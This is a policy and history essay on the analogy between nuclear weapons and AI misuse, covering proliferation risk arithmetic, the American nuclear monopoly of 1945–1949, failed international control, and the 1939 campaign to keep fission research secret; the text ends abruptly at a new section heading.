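# Nuclear Weapons as an Analogy for AI Misuse: Early Restraint, Terrorist Access and Deterrence

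## What the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI claims

People who worry about the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it with nuclear weapons. At first, only a few governments had nuclear weapons. These weapons could destroy cities, yet no state has used one in war since August 1945, and no terrorist group is known to have obtained one. Some people take that record as grounds for confidence about AI, while others warn that the conditions behind it may not hold for software.

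### The terms on the nuclear side

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. States produce this material by enriching uranium in centrifuges or by extracting plutonium from spent reactor fuel, both of which are difficult and expensive.

The physics offered no such obstacle. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), nuclear policy scholar Ankit Panda explains that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs, understood before the first test in July 1945 that there was no essential "secret" to protect. A determined state could work out the design. Efforts against proliferation, the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors who did not have it, have therefore concentrated on the material. The International Atomic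 Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of nuclear material in states without the bomb and inspects their sites to check that none of it goes into weapons. These accounts and inspections are called IAEA safeguards.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their combined inventory at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Russia and the United States own around 83 percent of the usable ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the treaty's nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. That bargain is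 under strain, and in May 2026 the treaty's review conference closed without a final document for the third time in a row.

### The terms on the AI side

In this comparison, the bomb usually corresponds to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

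A company that keeps a model's weights on its own machines retains some control over the model's use. It can add guardrails, which are training and filters meant to make the model refuse harmful requests, and it can close a user's account. It can also choose restricted release, giving only selected users access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of this control, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them. Users can then remove the guardrails easily and at little expense by training the model further, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*.

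The danger of access to a model depends on uplift, which is how much closer someone can get to a harmful goal with the model than without it. A model that repeats what is already in a library gives very little uplift.

For both nuclear weapons and AI, an early possessor is one of the first few states or companies to hold a capability, and its lead time is how long others take to match it. The American lead in atomic weapons lasted from 1945 to 1949. A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act as a government, such as a terrorist organisation or a criminal gang.

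Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening retaliation that outweighs the gain. Deterrence by denial prevents it by making success unlikely, for example with a guarded store of plutonium or AI guardrails that work. Unlike denial, punishment depends on attribution (establishing who carried out or supplied an attack) and on the attacker having something to lose.

### The argument in four steps

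The argument behind the comparison runs as follows:

1. The technology can cause catastrophic harm.
2. At first only a few states or companies hold it.
3. Those few have much to lose from its use, and they hold back.
4. The technology then spreads to other actors, some of whom may not hold back.

For nuclear weapons, the first step needs little defence. Panda recalls that in March 1945 the United States sent more than 300 bombers to burn Tokyo, killing over 100,000 people. In August, one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. For AI, the first step is a forecast about what people could do with a model's help, most often with biological weapons or cyberattacks on infrastructure.

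The third step means something different for a warhead and for a model. A government holds back by not detonating its weapon. An AI company rarely wants to attack anyone, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes the harm as occurring "downstream", when other people use released models maliciously. The company therefore holds back by not releasing the model, or by releasing it to fewer people. This conflicts with its business of selling access, while governments don't sell warheads to the public and so don't face that conflict.

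Nuclear history supports two readings of these steps. The hopeful reading is that restraint worked. Governments built tens of thousands of warheads and went through several severe crises without using the bomb again, while treaties and inspections helped limit the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Dan Hendrycks, director of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, took this view in 2023 when he cited successful cooperation to prevent nuclear war as a model for the effort AI will need.

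The fearful reading of the same facts is that restraint worked because so few had the weapons, and few had them because the material was hard to make. To illustrate this point, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Szilard would have tried to keep the discovery quiet, but to persuade colleagues to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government ban on nuclear physics would have set students guessing at the reason for it. Confiscating all the world's glass and batteries would have been close to impossible. Sooner or later the method would have reached people who wanted to use it for ideology, revenge or extortion, or just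 to see what would happen.

Bostrom calls people who would cause such destruction even if it greatly harmed them "the apocalyptic residual". This tiny fraction of humanity hardly mattered while only governments could build bombs, and Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky that bombs turned out to be hard to make. Eighty years of restraint by a few governments would then be very weak evidence of what would happen if thousands of private people held something comparable.

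Bostrom does not consider nuclear weapons safe in the hands of a few possessors, either. The American and Soviet arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and some historians think getting through the Cold War took a good deal of luck. If they are right, the hopeful reading is too generous even to these governments.

### What happens when there are many holders

A short calculation shows why the fearful reading puts so much weight on numbers. Suppose that *n* actors hold a weapon and that each has a probability *p* of using it in a given year. One actor refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If they decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one uses the weapon is whatever remains:

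1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If nine possessors each have a 0.1 percent chance of acting in a given year, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 0.9 percent. For a hundred thousand possessors with a chance of only 0.001 percent each, it is about 63 percent. The larger group is far more dangerous even though each of its members is a hundred times less likely to act.

| Holders | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one use in a year | Time until a use is more likely than not |
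|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 percent | 0.9 percent | about 77 years |
| 100,000 | 0.001 percent | 63 percent | about 8 months |
| 100,000 | 0.000009 percent | 0.9 percent | about 77 years |

The last row gives the annual probability per person at which 100,000 holders would be as safe as nine, roughly one in eleven million. All these probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Even so, the first row is a reason not to read too much into the nuclear record. Nine possessors at 0.1 percent each per year would have about a 51 percent chance of at least one use in eighty years, and for much of the period since 1945 there were fewer than nine. A world with that level of risk could easily have gone eighty years without a nuclear attack.

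In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) applied the same formula to the survival of civilisations. Sotos counted the "entities" able to end civilisation and gave each the same yearly probability of doing so. For nuclear weapons the count is about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, since only their arsenals are large enough. For biotechnology, Sotos used as a proxy the roughly 180,000 people with five or more publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Even with optimistic probabilities, the model gave a median survival time of decades to centuries. The result assumes a technique that does not exist yet, and publishing on genetics is weak evidence that someone could build and release a weapon.

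The formula also needs several assumptions, and actual cases can strain every one of them.

The formula assumes that holders act independently. Governments with nuclear weapons watch one another. The threat of retaliation makes each less likely to strike first, and a first strike would greatly raise the chance of a second. Users of AI models can be linked too, since thousands of people may use the same published trick to get past guardrails, and one fix may block them all. If holders tend to act together, the chance of at least one attack in a year is lower than the formula gives for the same *p*, but attacks are more likely to come in clusters.

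The formula treats all attacks as equally harmful. In the second row of the table, the expected number of attacks is one a year, about 111 times as many as in the first. If each did less than 1/111 of the damage of a nuclear strike, the world with 100,000 holders would suffer less on average than the world with nine. Bostrom makes a related point with two imaginary teams, each of five semi-skilled people working for a year. Most cities would probably survive in a world where such a team could make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but if a team could make a pathogen that kills billions, a single success would be a global catastrophe.

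*Equal probability.* The chance of an attack depends on how the probability is spread among holders, not only on the average. If 99,999 of 100,000 holders would never act and one certainly will, their average yearly chance is 0.001 percent, as in the second row, but the chance of an attack is 100 percent.

Sotos counts people as holders of a weapon only if they have the "full stack", meaning that they can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it. By that standard, access to a capable model does not by itself make 100,000 people holders of a weapon. How many of them qualify depends on how much the model helps them and on the practical obstacles that remain, and defences can lower the number further.

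### Who draws the comparison

Bill Gates compared AI to nuclear technology in 2019, before the current generation of models, calling both promising and dangerous. The comparison became common in policy debate in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to inspect, audit and restrict AI systems far beyond human ability. Eight days later, a one-sentence statement called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, also proposed an AI equivalent of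 the IAEA.

American officials have tended to draw on a different part of nuclear history. In 2024, Gibbons notes, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". They used the analogy to describe a race to win, which is nearly the opposite of what the 2023 signatories wanted from it. Calls for control have continued. In September 2026 a candidate to succeed Guterres asked for rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

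Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, has reviewed what scholars do with the comparison. For Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the starting point was a keyword search of two citation databases, a preprint server and the web, with further works added from reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and had to draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. That left 43, which fall into four problem areas:

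- the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it
- international security risks and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Most of the literature comparing nuclear weapons and AI is about rivalry between states or the design of institutions. No separate area covers misuse by terrorists or criminals. The topic comes up mainly in work on security strategy, in proposals to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors".

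Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, and working out where a nuclear concept doesn't fit AI can make the difference more precise. Nuclear history also offers examples of what to avoid. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and one of the reviewed studies predicts that rivals will reject AI proposals of the same kind. The analogy also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered giving up national control of nuclear technology. These uses are a fair answer to critics who think that listing the differences is enough to reject the analogy. But Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so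 they were likely to find some, and the review cannot show how often the analogy misleads policymakers.

### The disputed differences

Critics of the comparison share many objections. The one most directly relevant to proliferation is that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as fissile material. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, whereas the most important political use of fission is in weapons. It also argues that a state either has the bomb or does not, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees as its performance improves. Klyman and Piliero stress the role of companies in building AI, which produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

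There is also disagreement about the kind of harm to expect. After a roundtable of more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists summarized their view of the analogy as "informative and incomplete", partly because the effects of nuclear weapons are certain and fairly well understood, while those of AI are neither. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that harm from AI is likely to resemble a nuclear winter, with uncertain disruptions cascading through global systems, more than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack.

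## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Within 24 days it had bombed Hiroshima, on 6 August, and Nagasaki, on 9 August. Estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. This early use by the only country with the bomb fits poorly with the hopeful reading of nuclear history.

American restraint in using nuclear weapons began the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. The bombing order of 25 July had told the Army's air forces to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready, so the second attack needed no new decision from President Harry Truman. On 10 August General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman halted the atomic attacks and ordered that no more take place without his express permission. According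 to the diary of Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan announced its surrender five days later.

### A small and secret stockpile

For most of the next four years the United States had very few bombs. The official count comes from a table that the Department of Energy (1993) declassified after the Cold War.

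| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |

Until 1949 the average bomb had a yield of 20 to 25 kilotons, close to that of the Nagasaki bomb. The stockpile grew faster after tests in the Pacific in spring 1948 proved designs that needed less fissile material per bomb. It reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Fact Sheet* (2021).

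Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures for the early years, including 32 bombs for 1947 and 235 for 1949. The official series deserves more trust because it shows how many bombs were built and retired to reach each year's total. By either count, the United States had fewer than three dozen bombs two years after Hiroshima.

It is harder to say how many of them could have reached a target. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early stockpile consisted of unassembled parts. Putting one bomb together took 39 people more than two days. The finished weapon weighed about 4.5 tonnes, and crews had to hoist it into the aircraft from a specially dug pit. As late as 1948, only about 30 B-29 bombers had been modified to carry it, all at one base in New Mexico. A first strike that year could therefore have involved about 30 bombs at most, before any losses to Soviet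 defences. In 1947 the maximum was 13, because the stockpile held no more.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the early attempts to govern atomic energy, describes an American war plan of January 1946 for attacking 17 Soviet cities. The planners wanted 98 bombs and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the country had fewer than ten, and the bombers' planned bases had no loading pits or storage for atomic weapons. Hardly anyone knew how small the stockpile was. Truman himself was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal, head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, told him.

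### The debate over preventive war

Some people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, that a war between two nuclear powers would follow sooner or later, and that such a war would be much worse than one fought immediately. Zaidi and Dafoe list three American air force generals, Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, among those who favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy or have its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, though well known for his pacifism, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for lasting peace. One listener remembered Russell going further in a speech and calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union could build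 its own weapon.

Truman's government refused to wage preventive war, although its clearest refusals date from 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That April, the strategy paper NSC-68 rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke publicly in favour of a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force then suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. In a broadcast on 1 September, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

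The United States had practical as well as principled reasons not to attack Soviet atomic plants. It had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and the public wanted no new war. A strike would probably have started a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. The plants were also widely scattered, and American planners had so little intelligence on the Soviet Union that they struggled to choose targets.

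Complacency also played a part. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and officials who believed him felt no pressure to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think that a strike could have become a realistic option if officials had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its facilities were. Nobody can test this counterfactual, but it fits a memorandum that President Dwight Eisenhower wrote in September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test. In it he wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. If they are right, better information about the Soviet programme would have made the peace of the late 1940s less secure.

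### Berlin and Korea

The monopoly gave the United States less leverage than many officials expected. James Byrnes, secretary of state in 1945, hoped the bomb would make Soviet negotiators more accommodating, and turned to cooperation when it did not. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons.

Truman answered the blockade with an airlift. He also sent 60 B-29s to Britain. Newspapers described them as atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. In July, at the height of the crisis, the military asked for custody of the bombs, which the Atomic Energy Commission held. Truman refused. Lilienthal's journal records Truman telling the meeting that the bomb killed women and children and that "we have got to treat this differently from rifles and cannon". But in September he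 told the defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he would decide to use it if necessary, though he prayed he would never have to. NSC-30, a policy paper of the same month, required the forces to be ready to use atomic weapons and left that decision to the president. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

The Korean War was a harder test. When it began in June 1950, the United States had close to 300 bombs. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb but had little ability to deliver one, and North Korea and China had none. In late November Chinese troops drove the American army back in one of the worst retreats in its history. Truman told reporters on 30 November that there had always been "active consideration" of using the bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to argue against it. In April 1951 Truman went further than he had over Berlin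 by transferring nine complete bombs to the Air Force and sending nuclear-capable bombers to Guam. That autumn B-29s practised atomic attacks over North Korea with dummy or conventional bombs. The war ended in July 1953 without a nuclear strike. By then the American stockpile had grown well beyond its 1952 total of 841 weapons.

### Explanations for not using the bomb

Historians and political scientists have explained this record in several ways. Each explanation predicts different statements and actions by officials, so researchers can use the archives to help choose among them.

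If the United States held back because it had too few bombs, officials should have become more willing to use them as the stockpile grew. Scarcity certainly limited what the United States could have done to the Soviet Union in 1946 or 1947. But it can't have been the main concern of people who didn't know about it, and the planners of January 1946 assumed twenty times as many bombs as existed. By the Korean War, the shortage had eased considerably and was a much weaker reason for restraint, though commanders still wanted to save bombs for a possible war in Europe.

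Another explanation is that officials doubted the bomb would win a war. The best evidence is a secret report of May 1949 by a committee under General Hubert Harmon, which examined the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and might strengthen the population's will to fight. The practice flights over Korea raised a similar doubt, because pilots and intelligence officers could rarely find large groups of enemy troops in time to bomb them. These internal assessments are more convincing than public statements because the people who made them wanted to know whether the weapon would work.

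If American officials cared about reputation, they should have worried about how other people would react even where a strike looked militarily useful, as they did during the Korean War. A State Department memorandum of November 1950 warned that the bomb had a special status in world opinion, whatever its military results, and that using it on Asians a second time would greatly damage the American position in Asia. Attlee made the same point on behalf of European allies during his visit.

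Truman privately expressed moral revulsion at the atomic bomb in August 1945 and July 1948, when he had little to gain from doing so. The feeling was probably not widespread. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a 1947 poll in which most Americans were willing to start an atomic war. Truman also presided over the growth of the arsenal, and in January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. His revulsion made him reluctant to use atomic weapons, but his conversation with Forrestal suggests that he would have used them in a serious enough war.

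A further explanation is a nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, strong enough that governments treat it as a prohibition. Unlike one leader's conscience, a taboo also constrains leaders who don't hold the belief themselves. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has made the best-known case for this explanation, in articles from 1999 onwards and in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She found no taboo in 1945, an emerging one in Korea, and by 1991 one so settled that officials hardly treated nuclear use as an option.

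Some of the strongest evidence for the taboo comes from people who wanted to get rid of it. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953 record that Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. They would have had little reason to destroy a constraint that had no effect. But they may have felt it only as a risk of political damage, which is hard to distinguish from concern for reputation. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to speak of a "tradition" of non-use, which rests largely on the fear of harm to a government's reputation and which a government could abandon if enough were at stake.

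A survey experiment gives reason to doubt that the American public, at least, regards nuclear use as strictly forbidden. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. When both had a 90 percent chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent, about half did.

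The ideal evidence would be a case in which a government had plenty of bombs, a target on which they would clearly work better than any other weapon, and no fear of retaliation or disapproval. If it still refused to use them, only moral conviction or a taboo could explain the refusal. There has been no such case. Korea comes closest, but military doubts, allies' objections and moral reluctance all discouraged use there, so their effects are hard to separate. The documents may also hide moral objections, because an official may present them as doubts about effectiveness, which colleagues will take more seriously.

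The evidence favours the practical explanations for American restraint during the monopoly, with Truman's personal reluctance also contributing. On Tannenwald's own account, the taboo was too new to have had much effect before 1949. This weakens the case for expecting restraint from early possessors in general, because the United States was most restrained when it had few bombs and doubted their usefulness. The American case does suggest, however, that a habit of restraint can outlast the conditions that produced it.

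### The attempt at international control

Some Americans wanted to exploit the monopoly, while others wanted to give it up. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which they finished in March.

The consultants thought that inspections would not be enough as long as governments ran their own uranium mines and plants. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, to own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run civilian reactors on fuel from the Authority. Its plants would be spread across many countries so that no single state would seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand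 over its facilities, and finally its bombs, in stages.

The plan relied heavily on the untested idea that reactor fuel could be "denatured". The consultants hoped that mixing in another isotope, one very difficult to remove, would make the fuel unsuitable for weapons, so that it could safely go to national governments. Groves and several scientists attacked the idea as soon as the report became public, and later experience has shown that they were right. Without denaturing, the line between safe and dangerous activities was much less clear than the plan required.

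Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a messenger for other people's ideas and changed the plan considerably. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech the introduction of a revolutionary plan. Baruch's version left mining and refining to private companies. It added swift punishment for violators, which might include atomic attack, and removed the veto of the Security Council's permanent members in atomic matters. It would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage.

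Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse order. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. Since only the United States had atomic bombs, it would have had to disarm first and rely on Soviet promises. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

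The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was a serious obstacle. Henry Wallace told Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan required Moscow to disclose both before Washington decided whether to continue. A survey would also have given American bombers the locations of the Soviet atomic plants, which advocates of a preventive strike lacked. Better drafting would not have solved the problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and limiting them enough to remove that danger would have let a secret programme go undetected.

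Neither government was very committed to international control. Stalin had ordered the Soviet bomb programme to proceed at full speed after Hiroshima, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American supporters of control assumed that their country would stay ahead for years if the talks failed. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, and that clearer thinking or better diplomacy alone would probably not have prevented it. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content with junior status.

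### The McMahon Act and the Soviet bomb

With international control failing, Congress tried to keep nuclear knowledge within the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, put the American programme under civilian control and made it a crime to pass atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain.

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had secretly agreed to keep cooperating after the war. Most members of Congress didn't know about the agreement. Truman learned of it later and ignored it. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 therefore delayed the British bomb without stopping it, and contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons that it was meant to prevent.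 Full cooperation returned only in 1958.

The law came too late to keep much from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The American government had also released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, days after Hiroshima. Groves supported the release because he wanted to justify the project's cost and define what people could discuss in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had one revealing passage about a problem in the plutonium reactors removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers found it by comparing the two editions.

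Groves's twenty-year forecast rested partly on uranium. He had been secretly buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed control of 97 percent of its output. He was convinced that the Soviet Union had too little good ore and industrial skill. Because the buying programme was secret, only a small circle could examine his reasoning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the senior administrators of wartime science, had warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept such views from spreading. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that even in 1949, American intelligence thought a Soviet bomb most likely by mid-1953 and impossible before 1950.

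The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles on paper filters a few days later. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that some senior officials in Washington refused to believe it until they saw further evidence. The American monopoly had lasted four years and six weeks. The historian David Holloway estimates that without spies the Soviet Union would have needed until 1951 or 1952, so perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly by two or three years.

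### Lessons for AI

The AI governance researchers Zaidi and Dafoe are struck by how far the proposals for international control got in this period, and they infer that a sufficiently alarming technology can briefly make radical agreements possible. They also find that secrecy did harm, because it gave Groves influence over decisions that he got badly wrong and kept people who knew better from correcting his estimates. Their most uncomfortable lesson is that respectable people may start to recommend war when a rival is about to acquire a dangerous technology.

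Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, focuses on the leaks. According to Hatz, Ord expects that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would lose its key ideas to rivals, who would then follow close behind. He therefore rejects plans to postpone safety research until a leading developer is about to build a very powerful system, because that developer might have hardly any lead time in which to do the research.

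A RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), which Hatz also reviews, examines the negotiations over controlling nuclear weapons. Soviet suspicion of American dominance helped defeat the Baruch Plan, and the superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty only two decades later, when each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

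How far these lessons apply to AI is disputed. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little advantage once a country can reliably retaliate, and that AI has no obvious equivalent point, so the temptation to keep racing may last longer. The Modern War Institute doubts that anyone would notice a rival's decisive breakthrough in AI, which may leave no trace comparable to the airborne particles from a nuclear test.

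The more basic objection is that this is a single case. No other country has been the only nuclear power, and four years is a short time. Under the formula for repeated risk, a government with a 16 percent chance of using the bomb in any given year would have an even chance of getting through four years without using it. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of how restrained the United States was. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge the problem and recommend studying the many decisions within the episode instead of its result. That helps with questions such as how secrecy distorted the forecasts, on which dozens of people left records. It helps less with the decision to use the bomb, because Truman alone held that power from Hiroshima until January 1953.

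## Discoveries kept secret: fission in 1939–1940 and cryptography in 2026

In 1939, before the American atomic bomb project began, a few refugee physicists without government backing tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing research on uranium. In 2026, two AI companies found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and kept the details secret. In both cases the discoverers withheld knowledge rather than a weapon, and that kind of restraint works only until someone else makes the same discovery or steals it.

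### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard worried about publication years before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain a chain reaction. He patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Historians differ on his motive. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard mainly wanted to interest British officials in the idea, and failed. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

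The discovery of fission made the idea of a chain reaction practical. In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split also releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei and the reaction can grow. When news of the discovery reached New York in January 1939, Szilard took his worries to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down a remote possibility and Szilard by assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

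By mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission releases about two neutrons (the accepted figure is now about 2.5). The physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing.

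On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send their papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that publication could do no harm. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

The plan won more support than Fermi's first reaction suggested. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to back it. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future results. John Tate also joined. He edited the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly every important American physics paper. The organisers still needed the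 French to agree.

### Why Paris published anyway

Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski had already reported in March that fission releases neutrons. They had not yet published how many, and that number would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

Szilard had handled the French badly. In February he had written to Joliot-Curie that a cable about secrecy might follow, and then sent nothing for weeks. Two days after that letter, Fermi also wrote, mentioning his own fission experiments but not secrecy. The French concluded that they had competition and that Szilard had probably dropped the idea of secrecy.

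Joliot-Curie's group discussed Weisskopf's cable at length. Joliot-Curie believed in open international science. The group expected nuclear power long before any bomb, and feared losing the money to develop it if others published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, had the support of only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Even if everyone complied, private copies would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had meanwhile wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, which made the secret seem to be out already.

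Joliot-Curie cabled in early April that he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. By then the Columbia group had given up on secrecy and released its own papers.

Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Such a letter might have eased their doubts about whether others would comply, but it would not have removed their worry about funding. The plan also required every laboratory able to measure the neutrons to stay silent, because a single one that published would inform the rest.

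The French paper quickly persuaded George Thomson to warn the British government. In Germany, it prompted one physicist to write to the education ministry and two chemists to write to the War Office. Officially supported research began in both countries, and the paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists.

### How American journals came to hold papers back

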